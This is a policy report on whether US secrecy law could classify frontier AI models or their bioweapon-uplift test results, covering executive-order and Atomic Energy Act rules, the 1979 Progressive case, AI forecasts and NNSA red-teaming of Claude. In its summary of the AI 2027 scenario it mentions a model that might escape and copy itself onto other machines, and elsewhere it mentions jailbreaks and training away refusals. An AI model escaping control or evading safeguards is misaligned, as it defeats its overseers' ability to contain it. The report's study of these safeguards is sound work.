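# Biological and chemical weapons uplift findings as a trigger for classifying frontier AI models

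## Classified information and the meaning of “born secret”

When a government classifies information, it makes the information legally secret and limits access to people with a security clearance. Classified information in the United States includes war plans, intelligence sources and the design of nuclear weapons. Since May 2025, several companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) have announced that one of their models gives, or may give, serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. These announcements raise the question of whether the government can classify such a finding, or the model itself.

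Under US law, whether information about a weapon is secret depends on the kind of weapon and on who holds the information. Facts about the design of nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone works them out, even at home. Biology and chemistry have no such rule, so officials can classify information in those fields only if the government already has some control over it.

*Uplift* is the extra ability to carry out a harmful task that a person gains from using an AI model, compared with what the same person could do without it, usually with only the internet. A model gives no uplift by repeating a page that any search engine would find, even if the page is alarming. A *designation* is a developer's statement that a model has reached a risk level in the company's safety framework, or that the company cannot rule this out. A designation does not make anything secret or bind any official,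 although people sometimes describe it as a company "classifying" its model as high-risk.

### Weights, access and results

A demand to “classify the model” could be a demand for any of several things, and the law treats them differently.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and train away its refusals. Classifying weights would therefore be much like classifying a blueprint, with cleared staff, guarded machines and no copies abroad. It would also cost the company most, because the weights are what it has to sell. Secrecy would come too late for an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

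*Access* is the ability to ask the model questions, normally over the internet while the weights stay on the company's machines. Classification law deals with information, such as the model's answers, so it is poorly suited to restricting access, which is a service. A state that wants to limit access has to specify who may use the service, by contract, licence or export rule.

*Results* are the records of tests. A result may be one sentence in a public safety report or the whole file of questions, experts' marking notes and transcripts. The file can itself be hazardous, so officials might classify it and leave the sentence public. If they classified only the results, the developer could still sell the model.

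### The executive order: an official has to act

Most secret information in the United States is secret under a president's order, with no statute that names the subject. The present rules are in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information under it only if four conditions hold together:

1. The official has the authority to classify in the first instance. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, along with officials to whom they give it in writing.
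2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or has it under its “control”.
3. It belongs to one of eight subjects. The last on the list is “the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction”, a term that takes in chemical and biological weapons. Another is scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official judges that disclosure “could reasonably be expected to result in damage to the national security”, and can identify or describe the damage.

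A finding of serious biological uplift would meet the third condition easily and the fourth without much strain. The second is the difficulty.

If a company tests its own model with its own staff and money and writes up the result in an internal report, Obama's order does not cover the report, because the government did not commission it and does not own or control it. If the company instead runs the test under a contract with a federal laboratory, or the laboratory runs it, the government has produced the result or had it produced, and an official with the right authority can classify it the same day. Some cases fall in between, as when a company uses test questions that an agency supplied or sends the agency a copy of its report. The agency controls its questions and its own copy, but it is much less clear whether it controls the copy in the company's files, and the order does not define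 “control”.

The same reasoning applies to model weights. Information under the order includes “documentary material, regardless of its physical form or characteristics”, which seems broad enough to cover a file of numbers. But the order doesn't cover a model that a company trained for itself unless the government buys it, commissions it or otherwise takes control of it.

Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not and that connection meets the usual standards for classification. A transcript in which a model picks the relevant facts from a hundred open papers and puts them in order might well qualify. Once the government has the material, a developer's objection that its model only combines facts from textbooks and journals therefore carries little weight.

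Obama's order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition or spare an agency embarrassment, and from classifying basic research “not clearly related to the national security.” If an official has significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information must stay unclassified, though nobody can enforce that rule in court. Classification lasts ten years by default and usually twenty-five at most, though key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer.

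Under one provision, a company could have a duty to act before any official does. A government contractor, licensee or grantee that originates information it believes needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. This duty might affect a developer with federal contracts. The four conditions still apply, however, so it probably covers only work with a real link to the government.

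### The Atomic Energy Act: secret from creation

For nuclear weapons, Congress restricted information by statute. Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, written in or after 2002, describes how this happened. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left “basic scientific information” free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found that they could not separate the two. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another “in indescribable confusion”. News of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States broke early in 1946, and the Act that became law that August put nearly all atomic-energy information under control. Quist writes that this Act and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes, as of his writing, to establish a programme for restricting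 the spread of information.

The legal category is Restricted Data. Its definition, repeated in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers “all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons”, as well as data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified.

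Two features set this apart from the executive order. Nobody has to decide that a new fact deserves protection, because a fact that fits the definition is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Hence the phrases “born secret” and “born classified”. And the government needs no stake in the information. Private people can create Restricted Data without ever having seen a secret document, and the Act then forbids them to pass it to anyone without authorisation. Quist notes the odd result that somebody could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, for want of a clearance. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. By their account the government classified his work. (They also argue that an open-weight model might itself be born secret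 if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights.)

Despite the name "born secret," new information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until the Department of Energy's director of classification reviews it, under the Code of Federal Regulations as of July 2026. The director weighs, among other things, how widely known the information already is, whether it would help terrorists or would-be nuclear states, and what the public would gain from publication. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. Classifying information that a private party generated without a government contract is harder. The secretary or deputy secretary of energy must decide personally and in writing, and the department must publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not give any details. An earlier version of that rule dates from 1998, and the first use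 that Quist records was on 26 June 2001, for information about a laser method of separating isotopes.

The rules on isotope separation are also the closest thing in nuclear law to a capability trigger. Under the procedures Quist describes, research on most new separation methods can proceed openly until a method has a “reasonable potential” to yield useful amounts of special nuclear material. He remarks that such information is not born classified and becomes classified only in “adolescence”. A rule that classified AI test results above some measured level of uplift would work in roughly the same way, but it would need a statute or a government stake in the results, whereas the nuclear rule already has the Act behind it.

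Officials have rarely had to force private parties to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did. Quist counts one case in which the government had to sue a private party that would not comply.

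### The *Progressive* case, 1979

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to report on secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had no clearance, and his scientific training consisted of five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, with the Department of Energy's permission, he visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees. He pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from these visits and interviews and from published sources.

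On 27 February 1979 the department received the finished article and a letter from the managing editor asking the department to verify its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order.

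At the hearing on 26 March, the two sides disagreed about how much of the article was already public. The defendants maintained that any diligent seeker could find the same data. In an affidavit for the defence, Theodore Postol, who worked at one of the department's own laboratories, stated that a competent physicist could derive it all from an encyclopedia article. Government lawyers conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that the danger lay in “the exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another”. Bethe, whose article the commission had cut in 1950, now supported the government and swore that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew the design.

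Judge Warren (1979) granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Much of his reasoning resembles today's arguments about uplift. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. Even where the information was public, he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article could let a medium-sized nation “move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon” by helping it avoid some unproductive approaches, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of able scientists. As an example, he cited a French team of the late 1930s whose equation for a nuclear chain reaction left out an elementary step, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

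Warren then distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that the earlier study was historical, and that here Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosure. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that wrongly letting it publish “could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all”, a mistake nobody could correct afterwards.

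Warren also held that the threatened harm was so grave that an injunction would have been justified even without the Atomic Energy Act. If other judges agreed, the government could ask a court to stop the publication of a biological weapon recipe, even though no biological secrecy statute exists. Warren passed on a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that recombinant DNA, then a young technique for combining genetic material, might one day produce a similar conflict. But his test required direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and an injunction of this sort restrains particular defendants from particular disclosures, which makes it a poor tool for keeping a whole field secret.

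A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the library shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that the mistake had not put it in the public domain. Meanwhile Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out a bomb design of his own and described it in a letter to a senator. A small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its suit as moot. The Seventh Circuit ended the appeal on 1 October with *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), an entry that consists of little more than the word “dismissed”. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

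No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Zhang and Henderson describe Warren's ruling as not binding, but they use it as a guide to how a court might treat nuclear information in an AI model's output. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about classification. That seems too strong, unless "precedent" means only an example that another judge may follow or ignore. The ruling was a preliminary injunction from one district court, in a case the government abandoned, so it has very little power to bind future judges.

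The suit also revealed information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in April 1979 that the government's own affidavits had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could have done from open sources. Under the present Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on such information when it appears in print. An order suddenly classifying one AI company's biological test results would have a similar drawback, because outsiders could guess fairly well what the results were.

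### Biology and chemistry

Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for biology or chemistry, so neither field has a category like Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's rules presume that basic science, including chemistry, biology and medicine, is unclassified. Officials can therefore classify a biological or chemical finding only under the executive order, which requires the government to have a stake in the information.

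Research policy also leans towards openness. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of such research are to remain unrestricted “to the maximum extent possible”. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification. They may not impose other restrictions unless a statute provides for them. An academic team that measured uplift on a federal grant could reasonably claim this protection. A company's private testing of its own product fits less well, because the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development.

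The policy faced its hardest test in 2011. Two groups, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the researchers and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to enforce this request, which also came late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

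Public-health laboratories in countries with bird flu had a good reason to see the redacted details, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who should get them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board looked at revised manuscripts at the end of March and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. US officials relied on persuasion and classified neither paper, although the research was federally funded, the danger to millions of people was plausible and they had several months in which to act. The episode does not prove that they would never classify such research.

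Voluntary restraint has worked better when few people were involved. Quist recounts that American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the government asked them to. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. In 2002 the American Society for Microbiology adopted a milder form of restraint, screening papers submitted to its journals for information that others might misuse.

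The bird flu dispute also involved export controls, a different kind of law. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his manuscript to an American journal, and he applied for one under protest. Export controls let a state forbid the transfer of information to particular countries or people without a licence, but they do not make the information secret. US export controls cover privately owned technology but generally exempt published information. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is-informed" letter, as it did in the 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models. Patent secrecy orders also cover private inventions. Under a power that dates back to a 1917 statute, the government can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. It can only do this if someone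 has applied for a patent, however, and a company that keeps its weights as a trade secret does not need to apply.

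## Forecasts that weapons uplift would lead to classification

No statute makes biological information secret from the moment it is created, so a forecast that officials would classify an uplift finding should explain how they would come to do so. The best-known forecasts of state control over AI rarely explain this. Most focus on Chinese espionage, hacking or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They mention biological weapons in passing, or as a danger that the government hears about and accepts.

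### From a finding to a secret

Four things have to happen before a weapons finding ends in classification:

1. Somebody establishes that a model gives serious uplift.
2. Officials with the power to act believe it, and think secrecy is the right response.
3. Those officials have a legal power that reaches information in private hands.
4. When they use it, there is still something left to keep secret.

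Establishing uplift is harder in biology than in hacking, where testers can test a model's abilities on computers. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, says that detecting a comparable jump in biology would typically take slow, expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND adds that nobody can test the whole path to a weapon, because testers can't have a person build one. A finding will therefore usually be a judgement from partial evidence, which a reluctant official will have reason to doubt. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, says in the same article that scientists have not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

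The government could get the legal power in roughly three ways. Congress could pass a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. The government could buy or commission the work, which would give it the stake that Obama's order requires. Or officials could settle for a power to restrict information without classifying it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes two such powers, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Either could stop a company from moving its weights overseas. Unlike nationalisation, neither needs a vote in Congress, so an official in a hurry would probably try these first.

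The last condition may fail before officials act. A classification order comes too late if the developer has already published the weights or a foreign service has stolen them. A developer that announces a designation has also already made public the most important fact in the test results.

If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone could similarly be right that models will give uplift and still be badly overconfident about classification.

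### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its fourth part, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence, in some form, by 2027 or 2028. He mentions biological weapons in only one clause, as an example of the terrifying AI demonstrations that could be a trigger. He expects such demonstrations at some point, perhaps of a model “helping novices make bioweapons”, hacking critical systems, or doing something else. He puts more weight on spying, and thinks the discovery that China has infiltrated the AI companies is fairly likely to be a major factor in the eventual trigger. He also thinks no private company could hold off Chinese intelligence without the government's help.

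He forecasts that the research will become secret. A core team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling classified intelligence), with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He doesn't think this requires literal nationalisation. The companies might “voluntarily” merge, or form a joint venture that deals with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

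Aschenbrenner does not discuss secrecy law, but a contract would give the government the stake it needs to classify the work. Everything the project produced would then become secret, including biological test results, whether or not they were alarming.

He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He also expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials set up a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got about $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the report for months. This history weakens the case for expecting fast classification, because officials took most of a year to act on a friendly government's finding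 about a weapon, even with a war already on in Europe.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track, but most of the political ones had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and nobody had started a project under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Export controls had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or beyond. It also predates the orders of June 2026. Even so, it is evidence about the second step, because for two years officials didn't respond as Aschenbrenner expected, although the technology developed roughly as he predicted.

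### *AI 2027*: a finding that does not stop a release

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario written by a group of forecasters about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The first of its two biological findings comes in late 2025, when OpenBrain has a model that could substantially help terrorists design a bioweapon. The company assures the government that the model will refuse such requests, and releases it in early 2026.

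The second finding, in July 2027, is much worse. Outside evaluators get a newer model a week before launch, adapt it for the test and find it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The release goes ahead. Terrorists can't get much use out of the model while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, because it resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). So the biological finding leads to neither classification nor a delay, even though it is more alarming than any real designation and appears in one of the most detailed forecasts of state control.

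In the story, control tightens for other reasons. In January 2027 OpenBrain withholds a model after its safety team finds that it might be able to escape and copy itself onto other machines. Only an inner circle, including a few dozen officials, knows everything it can do. Officials who see it in February care most about its hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president declines and instead adds security requirements to its defence contract. Then China steals the weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. By May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners lose their places, as do people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathisers, whom the company fears as possible whistleblowers.

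As in Aschenbrenner's essay, the secrecy depends on a contract. The forecasters consider their story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In that period, the Defense Department only begins contracting with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research.

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Congress has by mid-2027 required companies to give the Department of Energy their frontier weights for national-security testing. The law follows months of public anger over unemployment and suicide, which peaks after deaths linked to one company's model. Officials could then classify the department's copy of the weights. Such a law would suit biological testing well, though no biological finding prompts it in the scenario.

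### Espionage, and control by degrees

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines how the United States might set up and secure a national superintelligence project. It describes the leading American AI companies as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also cites a formal recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a “Manhattan Project for AGI” (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities). The stated dangers are theft and sabotage, and the argument does not depend on any model having helped someone with a pathogen.

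Other researchers doubted in 2024 that there would be a single project. They predicted “soft nationalisation”, in which the government adds controls one by one as its security worries grow, and takes companies over only as a last resort. They argued partly that several of the parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, and that a takeover might weaken the American lead it was supposed to protect. Classifying AI research was one of many possible controls they listed, along with security clearances, licences and government seats on company boards. They cited the secrecy around stealth aircraft as a precedent for classification.

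The same researchers wrote the clearest scenario in which a biological capability leads to secrecy. In 2035, a biotechnology start-up working on vaccines discovers that its AI method also makes it easy to design exceptionally lethal viruses. The government buys the company, requires its staff to get security clearances, reserves the technology for itself and bans similar private research. These steps go smoothly because the danger is plain, officials accept it, the purchase gives them ownership, and the knowledge is still mostly inside one firm. A general-purpose model that a large company already sells around the world would be much harder to control this way. The researchers presented the scenario as an illustration and did not claim it was likely.

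In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) fell out over military use of the company's models. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review, says the dispute brought the question of state takeover into public view. The essay argues that whether either government takes over AI labs will depend on how it perceives the risk and on possible leaps in AI. Military use of models is a quite different reason for a takeover than the risk that terrorists could misuse them.

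### What officials told Andreessen and Horowitz

The forecasts above are guesses about future officials, but Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz say that actual officials have told them AI could be classified. The two run a venture capital firm that has backed several AI start-ups, and they met members of the Biden administration in the spring of 2024.

Andreessen described the meetings that December to Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials told him that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of the research community, and that it would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if it decided it needed to. According to Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials at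 the meetings planned to have a small number of large companies under complete government control and advised against founding start-ups at all.

Horowitz gave his own version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He had argued to a White House official that AI is at its core mathematics, so restricting models means outlawing some mathematics. “Yes, we can do that,” the official replied, and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified.

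Horowitz's version is narrower than Andreessen's. It concerns one field, in a decade when Congress restricted that field. The official was asserting a power in reply to a debating point and did not announce a plan. If Horowitz remembers the words correctly, the official was also too confident about the law, because no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers the mathematics of AI. Neither version ties the remark to biological or chemical weapons.

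The other evidence is thin. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) points out that nobody knows whom Andreessen met or how they would recall the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were much milder, such as asking companies to share safety test results. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that when Weiss asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Andreessen's story, he said “I don't think it's true”, and that he had heard nothing of the sort when he was in a room with officials and other companies. But her question was about a plan to protect a few large companies from competition, so his answer doesn't settle whether anyone talked about classification.

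MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reports that in March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a 2024 video of Andreessen. Sacks was an investor and Trump supporter at the time of the meetings, and he used the story to attack Anthropic for hiring Biden's former AI staff. His endorsement adds little support to Andreessen's account because it comes from a political ally.

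Horowitz is a better witness because he took part in the conversation, but he is also Andreessen's business partner, and the policy would have hurt their investments. Some official probably did make the nuclear comparison. As a forecast, the comparison had no date or stated trigger, and the administration whose officials made it left office in January 2025.

### The rival expectation: safeguards and licences

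Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes a different response to this sort of finding. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a given dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, a model could guide a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and its developer would have to make sure that consumers have no easy way to get that help. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company switched on in May 2025, follow this pattern. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they know what the tests found, so classifying the results would undermine it.

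In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a more compulsory framework for extreme risks from AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers of the largest models would have to notify a federal oversight body, secure their models and obtain a licence before deployment. The government would exercise real power over models by granting or refusing licences. Officials might still classify hazardous details in a licence application, so licensing and classification are compatible up to a point.

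Company practice in 2026 resembled what Karnofsky described. According to the Irish Times article, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users who want access to advanced capabilities, and Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous biological material.

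Aschenbrenner had considered and rejected this alternative. He thought regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly, but that competition could push companies to race ahead regardless of their promises, and that decisions would come too fast for careful evaluations and safety standards. He and Karnofsky disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress and how far to trust the companies. A biological finding alone wouldn't settle that disagreement, since Karnofsky could point to the safeguards that followed and Aschenbrenner could reply that they depend on the company's goodwill.

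### A “Mythos moment” for biology

Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in 2026 with its skill at hacking, and in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. After those events, the Irish Times quoted Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, as saying that he and his colleagues were anticipating “a Mythos moment for AI and Bio”. He expected it in the next year, potentially along with another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack or a real bioweapon incident.

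Hausenloy predicts a shock, which corresponds to the first of the four steps and perhaps part of the second. The US government used export law to restrict Mythos in June 2026 and lifted the controls within three weeks. If officials responded to a biological shock the same way, they would impose a temporary licence requirement and classify nothing.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, also takes the prospect seriously but thinks it would unfold differently. Cyberattacks are common, and government and industry have ways of sharing information about them. Demonstrable biological cases are rare, there are no established channels for sharing information about them, and what the government knows about hostile groups' efforts to acquire biological capabilities is already highly classified. She expects a period of high anxiety and few shared facts.

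She proposes a centre where agencies and companies would pool information about threats. She wants closer ties between them, with no higher barriers, to give company staff more access to existing secrets. The centre could also make the third step easier, since officials could classify the copies of biological findings that companies sent to it.

### What to look for by the end of 2026

Few of these forecasts predict much by the end of 2026. The table lists the developments each one implies by then and what would count against it.

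| Forecast or proposal | Expected by the end of 2026 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Growing alarm in Washington, and possibly the first moves towards a joint, secure research effort | No such effort by the end of 2028 |
| *AI 2027* | A defence contract with the leading company, but no general clearance requirement yet | Officials classify a model because of a biological finding alone |
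| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Pressure for tighter security against Chinese spying, with no fixed date | Officials lose interest in espionage at AI companies |
| Soft nationalisation | Several separate controls, most of them short of classification | A sudden takeover, or no new controls despite serious alarm |
| The official's remark to Horowitz | Nothing definite | None possible without a date |
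| Karnofsky's commitments | Designations followed by stronger safeguards | Developers make designations and release the models unprotected |
| The senators' framework | Steps towards a federal licence for the largest models | Congress leaves licensing alone |
| Hausenloy's “Mythos moment” | Perhaps nothing yet, since his year runs into 2027 | No biological shock by the second half of 2027 |

The simple claim that uplift leads to classification is easier to test than most of these forecasts. Developers began announcing designations in May 2025, so by the end of 2026 officials would have had about nineteen months to react. If the claim were right, one would expect an order classifying a company's biological results, a clearance requirement for staff who handle a designated model, or at least a bill creating a biological counterpart to Restricted Data.

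Officials might classify a result without telling the public. But a broad order would be hard to hide, because safety reports would stop including biological results, foreign employees would leave projects and independent testers would lose access. Observers would still need to establish the reason for the order. If a company stopped reporting results because its model had become too good at hacking, that would fit *AI 2027* better than it would fit any forecast about biological weapons.

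## Nuclear weapons information: government testing of Claude since 2024

In April 2024, a year before any developer announced a designation, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began secretly testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Officials did not need a new law to keep the work secret, because the Atomic Energy Act already makes weapon designs Restricted Data. These tests are therefore the best available example of how classification applies to a model that a private company sells to the public.

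### Who held the questions and the answers

Anthropic made the tests public in November 2024 through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA staff were red-teaming Claude, or trying to get it to do what it should not. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and believed that nobody had put a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

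Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that the government did the red-teaming itself because nuclear weapons information is uniquely sensitive. Anthropic told NNSA how it looked for risks in other fields, such as biology, and NNSA adapted those methods while keeping its knowledge of weapons within the agency.

This testing would be hard to arrange without government staff, because an examiner judging whether Claude has described part of a weapon correctly has to know the correct description, which is Restricted Data. Anthropic employees without clearances could not have written the hardest questions or recognised a correct answer to them. In its accounts, Anthropic does not mention whether any of its staff held clearances for the project. It says that NNSA staff asked the questions and that it later received material the agency had prepared for sharing.

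The results could be classified on two grounds. If Claude had worked out an unpublished detail of a bomb's design, the transcript would have been Restricted Data as soon as it existed. Officials could also classify the results under Obama's order because government employees produced them, even if Claude got everything wrong.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations for their own tests. In its March 2025 post, it called the partnership a success but gave no nuclear results. The same post includes charts comparing the scores of successive Claude models on laboratory virology problems with those of human experts.

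Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on the market while NNSA was testing it, and neither Anthropic nor the agency described the tests as a condition of release. Officials left the model on sale, which is weak evidence that they found nothing very alarming, because they might also have found a problem and asked the company to deal with it quietly. After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA did start building a safeguard together.

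### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic announced the safeguard in August 2025. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. (It has nothing to do with classification in the legal sense.) This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects like energy, medicine and policy. The two sides built it in four steps:

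1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

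Using artificial prompts meant that Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations, which is the reason a company spokesperson gave in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It also let NNSA confirm or correct labels without explaining what made a question dangerous, and a question can be worrying without containing any part of the answer. The list of indicators still gave Anthropic some idea of what the agency worries about, which is presumably why NNSA wrote it with its classification level in mind.

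In preliminary testing, the classifier labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It flagged no harmless prompts and caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it labeled the other 5.2% as benign.

About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, because the errors were all missed harmful prompts and made up 3.8% of the whole set but 5.2% of the harmful prompts. FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 80 harmless prompts the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% (by the usual rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of trials).

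That matters because far fewer than three-quarters of real conversations are harmful. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but any filter for rare events has this problem.

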